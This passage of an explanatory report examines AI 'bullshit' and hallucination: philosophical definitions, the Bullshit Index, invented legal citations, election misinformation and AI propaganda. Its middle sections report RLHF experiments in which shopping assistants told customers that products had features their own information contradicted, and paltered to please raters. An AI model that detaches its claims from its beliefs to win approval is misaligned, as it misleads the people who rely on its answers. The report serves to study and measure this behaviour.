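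Fisher suggests that developers could build in a check at several points. A system could compare a draft answer with reference texts before showing it to the user, or pass a question about the distance between two cities to software that calculates it. With such a check, the system could count as no longer bullshitting even if its sources were poor and its answer false, just as a person who sincerely repeats an inaccurate newspaper story is mistaken rather than bullshitting.

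One advantage of Fisher's definition is that researchers can investigate whether a system meets it. She assumed that an unaided language model does not assess its answers. Later evidence casts doubt on this, at least for some models. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 uses an internal confidence estimate when deciding whether to answer. The definition also does not cover a model that assesses an answer and then disregards the result. Similarly, a shop assistant who looks up a product and ignores the catalogue entry has still made the check that Fisher requires.

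Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) propose judging the output instead of the process behind it. Wyatt's talk on the debate, *Output first*, gives their reasons. Models tuned for correctness do seem to track truth, so complete indifference is a poor description of them, yet they still produce some text that is false, illogical or only apparently profound. Judging the text also avoids treating the program as a careless person, and it means that good answers don't count as bullshit. Wyatt contrasts a list of five nonexistent articles from ChatGPT with a report from Claude that finds real flaws in a draft paper. Both are bullshit by Hicks, Humphries and Slater's account, although few people would call the report bullshit.

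On Wyatt's own definition, a statement is bullshit if it is offered as a contribution to an inquiry but advances none of the inquiry's aims. He borrows an example from the philosopher Florian Cova, in which a waiter describes a dish as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence" and then brings sardines in oil. This definition is useful for judging what reaches the reader, but it also makes an out-of-date bus timetable bullshit, even if the printer took every care. Ignorance and indifference can produce the same sentence, so a definition based on the sentence alone cannot distinguish them.

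*Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (Routledge, 2025) argues that Fisher, Tigard, and Gunkel and Coghlan either fail to answer the argument on its own terms or answer only part of it. This criticism is partly justified. Tigard and Fisher rely on aims or speech, although soft bullshit was meant to require neither, and Gunkel and Coghlan replace Frankfurt's concept with another.

*ChatGPT is not bullshit* (Routledge, 2025), a shorter article for Times Higher Education, bases its reply on Frankfurt's moral purpose. It argues that bullshit threatens respect for truth because the bullshitter has an ulterior motive. An actor rehearsing a play doesn't care whether the lines are true either, but no one calls that bullshit. Routledge thinks that chatbots have no such motive. He adds that they can track truth indirectly, just as a compass helps people find geographic north although it responds only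 to the Earth's magnetic field.

A system can use truth without caring about it, just as a compass needle depends on where north is without caring about north. Hicks, Humphries and Slater write mostly about concern, and they already grant that ChatGPT is more accurate than chance, so the comparison does not refute them. But for people who rely on a model's answers, how much those answers depend on the truth matters more than whether the model cares about it, and that dependence can vary between models. Routledge's point about motives needs qualifying, because training can give a model something that works like an ulterior motive, such as producing whatever pleases the customer.

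### Measuring indifference

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what such training does. They disagree with critics who say that AI systems have no beliefs in any meaningful sense. They define a model's "effective belief" as how it internally represents the facts, and its "effective intent" as the outcomes it prioritizes. On their account, a model is indifferent to truth to the extent that its claims do not depend on its beliefs.

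Their measure, the Bullshit Index, uses two numbers for each statement. The belief, p, is the probability that the model gives to the statement being true. The researchers obtain it by asking the model a separate multiple-choice question and reading off the probability of its answer. The claim, y, is 1 if the model told the user that the statement is true and 0 if it told the user that the statement is false. The index is then:

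r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claimed were true, and μ₀ is its average belief in those it claimed were false. The standard deviation of the beliefs is σ, and q is the share of claims that were "true". The result, r, is an ordinary correlation between −1 and 1.

Suppose that an assistant's beliefs that four microwaves have a child lock are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives a σ of 0.316. If it tells customers that the first two have the lock and the others do not, the average belief is 0.8 behind its "yes" claims and 0.2 behind its "no" claims. Half the claims are "yes", so the square root is 0.5, and r is (0.6 / 0.316) × 0.5, or about 0.95. The index is 0.05. Other patterns of claims give different results:

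| Claims about the four microwaves | Correlation r | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, no, no (sincere) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| no, no, yes, yes (lying) | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| yes, yes, yes, no (too optimistic) | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| yes, no, no, yes (indifferent) | 0 | 1 |

A liar and a sincere assistant both score low on the index, which fits Frankfurt's view that a liar responds to the truth. The sign of r distinguishes the two. An honest mistake also scores low, because the formula compares claims with the model's beliefs and not with the facts. The formula gives no value for an assistant that answers "yes" every time, because there are no "no" claims to average, even though this looks like the plainest case of indifference.

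### The shopping assistant

The main experiment used a simulated online shop. A customer sees three products and their prices and asks for a particular feature. The assistant also has a list of each product's features. Liang and colleagues made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios, which differed only in whether the assistant's list showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or did not specify.

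They ran the scenarios on two Meta models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. Another language model then classified what the assistant claimed in each reply. The table gives the share of replies in which the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the assistant knew | Llama-3-8B before RLHF | Llama-3-8B after RLHF | Llama-2-7B before RLHF | Llama-2-7B after RLHF |
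|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

The three versions were equally common, so these figures also show how reliable a "yes" was for a customer. Before RLHF, the list supported about 73% of Llama-3-8B's claims that the feature was present. After RLHF, it supported only 39%.

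One example shows how indifference to truth differs from ignorance. A customer wanted the cheapest microwave with a quick-start button. The list showed the button on two models, at $471 and $566, but had no information about it for a third, at $377. Before RLHF, Llama-3-8B correctly reported that two models had the button and that the third was unclear. It then recommended the $566 model, having described $471 as "slightly higher". After RLHF, it correctly identified $377 as the lowest price but stated that all three microwaves had the button. Unlike the earlier mistake about price, which helped no one, this invented detail made the recommendation more attractive.

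The Bullshit Index, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). A separate measure of how closely the claims followed the information in the list fell from 0.575 to 0.269, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one.

The models' beliefs changed much less than their claims. RLHF increased the share of explicit claims most when the model's own estimate was low. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become more "uncommitted to reporting" the truth than confused about it.

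### How rewards can separate claims from beliefs

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Imagine a rater who sees the prices and the reply but not the list of features. The rater gives 5 points for "yes, it has the feature", 3 points for a disappointing "no", and 1 point for a "yes" that turns out to be false. If the rater discovers a fraction c of the false claims, a false "yes" earns on average

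5 × (1 − c) + 1 × c = 5 − 4c

False claims earn more than 3 points on average whenever the rater discovers fewer than half of them. A rater who discovered one in ten would give them an average of 4.6 points, so training would make them more common. A true "yes" earns 5 points, so training favours "yes" whatever the list shows. No one rates the model's answer to a private multiple-choice question about the feature, so the reward puts no direct pressure on the model's belief, although changing the model's weights may still affect it.

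More than 80% of replies received the top satisfaction rating after RLHF, a rise of 48% by Liang and colleagues' count. They also looked for four rhetorical forms that they treat as bullshit:

- empty rhetoric, which adds no information;
- weasel words, such as "may help in some cases";
- unverified claims;
- paltering, which uses true statements to mislead.

In the shop, paltering increased by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%, while the others increased less. On two other sets of questions, the increases were between about 4% and 10%.

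Paltering also became more harmful to customers. The researchers estimated from evaluators' purchases after the conversations that paltering reduced the value of the outcome by 0.49 points before RLHF and 0.89 points after it. The harm from unverified claims hardly changed. Fact-checking can miss paltering, because each sentence of a paltering reply can be true. For example, an assistant can advertise an investment fund's strong past returns and omit its high risk without stating anything false.

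The RLHF experiments used two small models, and the training rewarded immediate satisfaction much more exclusively than a commercial developer is likely to. They show that RLHF can make a model's claims diverge from its beliefs, but not how much this has happened in current products.

The researchers also relied on automated judges, which is a minor concern for the headline figures because the judge only had to detect whether a reply claimed a particular feature. The concern is greater for the rhetorical forms, since people disagree about what counts as paltering. When 1,200 participants judged a sample of replies, agreement between them was only 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automated judge matched the majority in 70% to 90% of cases.

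The measure of belief uses the probabilities of the model's answers, so it is less direct than a probe of the model's activations. Cooney and colleagues found that a lie detector based on output probabilities became much less accurate on models trained to lie. If RLHF taught a model to give its pleasing answer to the private question too, the model would look sincere and the index would be too low.

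Liang and colleagues also report index scores of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models, on a set of consulting and sales scenarios. These scores are hard to interpret, although they look alarming. The researchers used only scenarios in which the assistant's instructions contained an unfavourable fact, such as that a fund involves high risks, and tested whether the assistant disclosed it. A model that reads its instructions should believe nearly all of these facts. Its beliefs would then hardly vary, so a correlation with them is not very informative. Some instructions also told the assistant to sell the product, so some of the evasion came from following instructions.

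The same scenarios give better evidence about conflicts of interest. Prompts telling models to serve both the user and a company increased unverified claims by about 26% in GPT-4o-mini and 27% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A prompt can therefore have a similar effect to a training reward without changing what the model has learned.

### Two diagnoses and their remedies

The Bullshit Index depends on the model having internal beliefs. If no internal state of the model varied with truth, p would be just another output, and a low correlation between p and the model's claims would show that its outputs are inconsistent, not that it disregards what it believes. A critic who cites the shopping experiment as evidence of indifference therefore cannot consistently hold that the model does not represent truth.

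DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, tries to avoid this commitment. DeVilling argues that RLHF makes models indifferent to truth, because raters prefer confident, complete answers to admissions of ignorance, but denies that the models have beliefs. The argument works for a chatbot that promises a parcel within three to five days without access to any delivery records. It works less well for another of DeVilling's examples, a model whose internal probabilities show only 60% confidence while its answer expresses no doubt. DeVilling objects that the answer conceals the model's uncertainty, but it can do so only if the model has an internal estimate to conceal. DeVilling also overstates the case by writing that truth has no influence on the reward. Raters catch some falsehoods, and the calculation above shows that the result depends on how many they catch.

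A model that does not represent truth is automatically indifferent to it in the soft sense, so Hicks, Humphries and Slater can hold both views without contradiction. But ignorance and indifference are competing explanations of a particular false answer. Either the model lacked the relevant information, or it had the information but the information did not control the answer. The same model can have different faults on different questions.

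A model that lacks a fact, such as a stranger's birthday, needs a source for it, such as a search engine or a database. Better rewards can train the model to answer "I don't know" but cannot supply the date. A model that disregards information it has needs different rewards. Raters judging shopping advice could see the product's specifications, or wait to rate the advice until they learn how the purchase turned out, an approach that Liang, Hu and others explored in an earlier paper on "hindsight simulation". Developers could also compare a model's claims with its internal estimates, though this will be harder where post-training has changed how the model represents sycophantic answers, a change that Ying and colleagues found in Llama models.

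Hicks, Humphries and Slater are right to warn that the word "hallucination" can suggest the wrong fix, but "bullshit" can do so too if the model lacks the facts. Developers can test which fault a model has by giving it the missing fact and asking again. In the shopping experiment, the RLHF-trained Llama-3-8B said a product had the feature in 84.5% of cases when its list did not specify it, and still did so in 67.9% of cases when the list showed that the feature was absent.

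## Harm from false answers that people rely on

A shopper who buys the wrong microwave because a chatbot invented a feature loses the same money whether the model lacked the fact or had it and didn't use it. That error harms one person. For such errors to damage a society, a false answer has to sound right enough for people to act on it without checking. It also has to spread, either because many users get the same wrong answer or because it enters a record that other people trust.

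People tend to make different errors. If a thousand clerks give the voter registration deadline from memory, some will give a date that is too early and others one that is too late, and a voter who asks two clerks may notice that their answers differ. A model that has learned the previous election's deadline can give that date to everyone who asks, and a voter who asks again may get the same answer.

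Readers who would doubt a chatbot's claim have no particular reason to doubt the same claim in a newspaper they trust. The Times presented an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, as a remark he had made, according to a correction that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog.

### Careless speech and a duty to tell the truth

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, use the term *careless speech* for answers that are plausible, helpful and confident but contain inaccuracies, misleading references or bias. Obvious hallucinations worry them less than small errors and oversimplifications, which can convince experts as well as lay people and are each too minor for anyone to complain about. They predict that the effects will accumulate over the years, making what people know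 less accurate and more uniform. For example, millions of students might ask what caused the First World War and receive much the same paragraph, whose sentences could all be defensible even though it presents the view of one school of historians as settled opinion.

Their argument rests partly on the claim that language models do not represent truth. They call the models "incidental truth tellers", whose correct answers are an accident of probability and human feedback, and they deny that models have any internal conception of confidence. Later experiments found that Gemma 3's internal estimate of its own correctness affects whether it answers, which is evidence against this denial. But the idea of careless speech does not depend on the denial. People call speakers careless when they could have taken more care, so a developer whose model has a usable signal of its own errors has less excuse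 for ignoring that signal.

Wachter and colleagues found few duties to tell the truth in European law, and these mostly bind particular professions, sectors or state bodies, and rarely private companies. Laws on defamation, privacy and discrimination do not cover the problem either, because a slightly misleading answer about history, for example, does not defame anyone. The most promising precedent they found is a German case in which the Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions, even though Google had not written them in the ordinary sense. Its software had assembled them from what other people typed, much as a language model assembles an answer.

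"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" proposes a new legal duty for companies that provide general-purpose models and products built on them. These companies would have to reduce careless speech and align their models with a diverse, representative range of reliable sources. Open, democratic processes would guide the alignment, which is meant to address the worry that a company or a ministry would decide what is true.

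The duty would be hard to enforce, because a court needs to be able to recognise a breach. Wachter and colleagues themselves write that the harms of careless speech are difficult to measure. A judge could easily establish that a chatbot gave the wrong registration deadline, but would find it much harder to establish that a paragraph about 1914 was too simple or had made anyone's knowledge more uniform. The duty would therefore be easiest to enforce against plain errors, which are not the main concern of Wachter and colleagues.

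A narrower proposal avoids some of these problems. In a passage that Willison quotes, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that the law should treat an AI system as an agent of whoever deploys it. A company would then be as liable for a false summary written by a machine as for one written by a person. This requires no new concept of truth and removes an incentive to replace people with less reliable software. It would do little about careless speech, because human writers are free to oversimplify.

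### Why models still give false answers

Kalai and colleagues describe hallucinations that arise because a model is badly suited to a task, as well as those caused by a missing fact, such as a private person's birthday. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered "2" or "3". The model receives the word in chunks of several letters, which makes counting individual letters awkward. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

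Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. It would also be much less useful. Developers have to choose how confident a model must be before it answers, and nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for answering "I don't know".

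Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose chance of being right is p can then expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure expects to lose a point by answering. Such a target would suit questions about voting deadlines or drug doses, where a wrong answer does more damage than no answer.

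Some theoretical work defines hallucination without reference to facts about the world, so reducing hallucination in that sense would not remove every false answer. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up to an earlier version of Kalai's theory, points out that this version has no semantic notion of truth, which means a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only if it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia. A model that repeated an outdated page would not be hallucinating by this definition, but it would still misinform its users.

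No single error rate describes late-2026 models, because the rate varies widely with the question and the definition of an error. The best measurements cover courts and elections, where they can be compared with what happened to the people and institutions involved.

### Invented cases in court filings

In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The lawyers had used ChatGPT for research, and the brief cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database, the lawyers stood by the cases when the court challenged them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith because of their conduct after the challenge, not because of the original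 mistake.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, records decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with some in which AI use was only alleged. His total was 712 in late December 2025, with about 90% of the decisions from that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It was 1,455 by 17 May 2026 and 2,203 in October 2026, according to Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). Of those 2,203 decisions, 1,264 were from 2026.

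Most of the people involved had no lawyer. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in the database on 12 October 2026. Of these, 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 concerned lawyers. Entries involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In the lawyers' cases with a recorded sum, the median was $3,000 and the highest was about $110,000.

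These counts include only detected cases, so they cannot be used to calculate an error rate. No one knows how many filings contain AI-generated text or how many invented citations pass unnoticed. Some of the growth may reflect more alert judges and opposing lawyers, but AI use has also grown. In a survey cited in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Nadia Hicks, 2026), 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

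In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each at some time been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations in legal databases and counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. GPT-3.5 models hallucinated around 25% of their citations. The best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, hallucinated 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, hallucinated 6.57%.

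The newer models also put more citations in each document and chose more obscure cases, which take longer to check. At an error rate of 6.57%, a brief with ten citations has a 49% chance of containing at least one invented citation if the errors occur independently. The real chance is probably lower, because errors are likely to cluster in briefs on difficult subjects. But a lawyer who checks two of the ten citations and finds them sound still knows little about the other eight.

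Citing a real case can also mislead a court. Demir reports that in 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database, someone cited a real authority for a point it does not support. Demir tested language models for this weakness with passages from American court opinions, each of which cited an earlier case. Demir removed the words stating what the earlier case had decided, and the model had to choose them from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the right option with a similar one from another case, so that the correct choice was "none of the listed holdings". Six general language models, mostly inexpensive ones from 2026, picked a wrong option in 38% to 86% of these items. When the right option was present, each of them chose "none" less than 8% of the time.

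This fits Kalai and colleagues' account of grading, but the figures are not error rates for everyday legal research. Demir chose wrong options that closely resembled the right one, set the models to do little or no reasoning, and gave them only the passage. Access to sources helps, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which commercial legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

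Invented citations existed before language models, but Liu and colleagues describe them as rare. Their citation-checking software found several errors in briefs from before 2022, so human lawyers are an imperfect standard. But careless lawyers more often cite the wrong page than invent a complete judicial opinion with quotations.

Courts bear much of the burden. When the person filing a document does not check it, opposing lawyers, clerks and judges have to. Liu and colleagues quote a judge who called this an "enormous waste of judicial resources". A New York judge warned that such errors cost the other side money and could harm the reputation of the courts, AFP reported. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win despite such errors because they were right on the merits.

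AI help with legal documents also has benefits, although no study has counted them. Courts have recognised that people without lawyers have the most to gain from it. Some of the 885 Americans in the database might otherwise have filed nothing, or something worse. But people without lawyers are also the least able to detect an invented case, since they usually cannot afford the commercial databases that lawyers use.

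The court cases are the right kind of harm to count as societal, because they burden a shared institution and hurt people who never used a chatbot, but their scale is still modest. American courts receive tens of millions of new cases a year, while the whole database contains about 2,200 decisions worldwide. So many errors come to light because opposing lawyers have a strong motive to check each other's citations. The damage would be far greater if judges regularly cited invented authorities in their judgments and later courts relied on them. Demir notes that judges' own orders are already among the documented cases, but the evidence so far shows that false citations have wasted people's work, not that they have distorted the law.

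### Wrong answers about voting

In elections, by contrast, no opponent checks what a chatbot tells a voter, and a voter who learns the correct deadline a day late cannot appeal.

McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR on a continuing study of seven chatbots and AI search tools by the consultancy Dewey Square Group for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics collected in October 2026 were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% of answers had errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or skipping a required step.

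Error rates varied more by chatbot than by question. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. In one example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that the researchers had used its developer interface for part of the work, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's answers through that interface with those on the website and found them similar. Without seeing that comparison, outsiders cannot tell how often Claude would have given a typical user wrong or outdated information.

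A larger test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, found similar overall figures. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models in June 2026, with web search on, using 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish. In English, 12% of answers were outdated or inaccurate. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the election date as 4 November, a day late. Another 16% of the English answers were incomplete or unclear. These are a good example of careless speech, because they got the main point right but omitted details a voter might need to meet a deadline or avoid having a ballot rejected.

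Outdated and inaccurate answers were more common in Spanish, at 18%, and only 55% of answers were both accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English. An error rate that differs by language can affect one group of voters more than another, even if the developers don't intend it. The difference between models was larger, with GPT-5.5 giving accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions and Muse Spark to 61%.

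Other tests have produced much higher figures:

| Test | Date | What counted as an error | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Democracy Projects | early 2024 | Most expert testers judged the answer inaccurate | about half |
| Forum AI | May 2026 | At least one factual error in an answer about elections | nearly 36% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, English | June 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
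| De la Fuente and colleagues, Spanish | June 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate | 18% |
| Dewey Square Group | October 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate, on voting logistics | 13.9% |

In the 2024 test of five models, Meta's Llama 2 gave the answer that Californians could vote by text message, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. No American state allows this. Forum AI's questions were about elections in general and were part of a set of more than 3,100 on the news, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). A long answer about a campaign contains more claims than an answer about a polling place, so it has more chances for error. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states that had recently changed their rules, which should raise their figures above the national average, and asked each question only once.

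Many people were exposed to such answers. On the day of the November 2026 midterm elections, more than 5% of American conversations on Claude's website were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most of these users wanted information. However, none of the studies tracked whether people voted. Someone who gets a wrong date from a chatbot may also see the right one on a poster or ballot envelope, and nobody has counted how many people failed to vote because a chatbot misled them.

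Some evidence shows that language models can inform voters well when they have reliable facts to work from. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas that compared an AI voter guide, which drew on the nonpartisan site Ballotpedia, with whatever source the voters preferred. Users of the guide reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility to the other party, and their choice of candidates matched their own policy views more closely. However, intentions are weaker evidence than votes, and the results may not apply to general chatbots, which are not tied to a curated source.

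The voting errors could cause societal harm because a model can give the same outdated deadline to thousands of people in one district, and a few hundred votes can decide a close election. So far the errors are a measured risk, and individual victims are hard to find.

### News and health

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Poor sourcing was the most common, at 31%, and 20% of answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information.

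The 45% would include an answer with a correct fact and a link to the wrong article, so it does not estimate how often the chatbots reported something false. The accuracy figure is more relevant to careless speech, and one answer in five is a high rate for a service that people use to follow events. The study did not measure what readers came to believe as a result.

The harm also depends on what people would have read instead. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared AI tools with ordinary search results on false stories spread by foreign governments. Chatbots with web access exposed users to unchallenged falsehoods less often than the search results did, but the AI summaries at the top of search pages did so more often. A chatbot can therefore make many mistakes and still be better than the alternative. The summaries are more troubling because people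 see them without choosing to ask an AI system anything.

A wrong answer about health can injure someone quickly. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name the conditions that might be responsible and decide what to do, such as stay at home or call an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, which for many was a search engine.

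The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the descriptions directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 45%. They did no better than the control group on either measure. Some users left out important symptoms, and others did not recognise a correct suggestion when the model gave several.

So a test of a model on its own can greatly overstate how much it will help people. The experiment also gives little support to the claim of large harm, because chatbot users chose the right course of action about as often as the other participants. The experiment used models from 2024, and participants who were only imagining their symptoms may have taken less care than sick people would. The results don't rule out individual cases of harm from medical advice. Showing a general decline in how well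 people look after their health would require different evidence, such as a rise in late diagnoses among people who consult chatbots.

### What happened to Stack Overflow

Marcus's clearest early example of societal harm was Stack Overflow. In December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release, users had posted so many ChatGPT answers that the site banned such answers. Its explanation, which Marcus quoted, was that "the average rate of getting correct answers from ChatGPT is too low". Marcus predicted that if users kept posting them, worthless code would make the site's database of more than 30 million questions and answers untrustworthy, programmers would stop visiting, and the site would die.

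Fluent errors were especially harmful on Stack Overflow because a volunteer could produce a chatbot answer in seconds, while another volunteer might need many minutes to find out why the code failed. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir et al., 2024) later checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from the site and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. Programmers in the study overlooked the errors 39% of the time.

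The ban stayed in force, but the number of new questions posted on the site still fell from roughly 100,000 a month shortly before ChatGPT appeared to a few thousand a month by the end of 2025. The number was already falling before ChatGPT, and some programmers had long complained that the site was unfriendly to beginners, so language models cannot account for the whole decline.

If false answers had driven programmers away from Stack Overflow, the quality of posts there should have fallen first. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative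 to these sites. Both experienced users and beginners posted less. The quality of posts, measured by other users' votes, did not change significantly.

This pattern fits substitution much better than pollution. Programmers stopped asking in public because they could ask a chatbot in private, get a reply at once and test the code themselves. A chatbot that was wrong half the time could still be worth trying if each attempt took a minute and failures were obvious. The evidence does not rule out harm from false answers, because the ban and the volunteers who enforced it kept many of them off the site. Without that work, false answers might also have contributed to a collapse in the way Marcus described.

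Marcus was therefore right that language models threatened Stack Overflow, but probably wrong about the main reason, because a chatbot that produced only worthless code would have sent programmers back to the site. The decline counts as societal harm under this report's definition, since a public store of answers that anyone could read and correct is no longer growing as fast. Millions of programmers also gained a faster source of help. Whether that gain outweighs the loss depends partly on where people will find answers about new tools once fewer programmers discuss them in public.

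## Harm from mass-produced persuasion and falsehood

Stack Overflow could ban ChatGPT's answers because most of the people posting them meant no harm. Marcus expected governments and swindlers who spread falsehoods on purpose to show no such restraint, and to use language models to attack social media and build fake websites on a larger scale than ever before.

### The price of propaganda

Marcus based his argument on cost. By December 2022, a customer could buy a custom-trained language model for less than $500,000, about what Russian troll farms spent every two weeks in 2016. The customer would own the model permanently, and Marcus expected the price to keep falling.

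Frequent errors usually put buyers off even a cheap product, but Marcus thought propagandists would be an exception. For them, he wrote, hallucinations are "not an obstacle, but a virtue". He cited a 2016 report by RAND, an American research institute, on the "firehose" model of Russian propaganda, which aims to spread many claims and leave people uncertain. For example, a government that has shot down an airliner and wants to escape blame could use a model that contradicts itself to write ten conflicting explanations. The government would succeed if readers gave up on finding out what happened.

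Mass-produced propaganda does not require the model to represent truth. The propagandist decides what to say and to whom, and can check whether it works, while the model only supplies the wording. Saba's objection that a language model cannot tell which steps of a plan have succeeded does not apply here, because a person keeps track of the plan.

The fear of mass propaganda could still be mistaken. Marcus pointed to Galactica, a language model that Meta withdrew three days after its release, following reports that it could produce political and scientific misinformation. Those reports showed how easily a model can write falsehoods, but falsehoods have to reach readers to do harm.

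### Supply, demand and attention

Some computer scientists called ChatGPT a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense but denied, in the same month, that misinformation would soon overwhelm the web. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) later set out the sceptical case in detail in *Misinformation reloaded?*. They argue that falsehoods were plentiful and free to read long before ChatGPT, yet the average internet user sees very few of them. A small and very active group reads most of the misinformation. These people seek it out because they distrust institutions or hold strong partisan views, and they already find as much as they want. Extra supply would spread further only if some demand remained unmet, and people don't gain reading time when text becomes easier to produce.

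How much cheap text matters depends on a campaign's other costs. If it costs a dollar to show one message to one reader, and 2 cents of that goes on writing, free writing saves 2%. If a swindler pays assistants to write personal replies to each victim, and writing takes up 60 cents of every dollar, free writing saves 60%, and the same budget reaches two and a half times as many victims. The sceptics' argument therefore works well for posts and articles that one person writes and thousands can read, but less well for conversations.

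Marcus partly concedes the point about distribution by proposing remedies that restrict reach. He wanted social media companies to remove users who regularly post misleading automated text and to verify account holders' identities more strictly.

The sceptics also doubt that better-made falsehoods would change much, because most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would never see them. Language models can help reliable journalists too, and misleading content is so much rarer than reliable content that its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much for language models to help it more overall. Forgers have had Photoshop for decades, but fact-checkers still struggle more with real pictures taken out of context than with sophisticated fakes.

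Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive news media. Even where the average is low, a minority can be large enough to matter, for example in a town where rumours set off a riot. In a footnote, they set aside as "entirely speculative" the possibility that chatbots could befriend people at scale and then feed them misinformation. But human labour had been the main expense in doing this, so cheap text could make the most difference here.

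### Elections since 2024

Marcus had written that society was "almost certain to be overrun by a tidal wave of misinformation". The many national elections held in 2024 were an early test of this forecast. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the evidence and concluded that the predicted outsized effects of generative AI had not happened, and that traditional sources of influence had overshadowed it. Marcus's forecast was wrong for the two years after he made it, at least for elections.

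The review does not rule out a small effect, because many things move votes at once and no one could detect a shift of half a percentage point in an election result and trace it to chatbots. Simon and Altay had also predicted in 2023 that the effects would be modest, so they were partly judging their own forecast.

Supply has grown much as Marcus expected. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that AI writes a growing share of social media posts, and to reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations use it to hold text conversations with voters. These reports show that propagandists have adopted AI, but not how many people read the messages or changed their minds, and an operation can produce a great deal of text without finding an audience.

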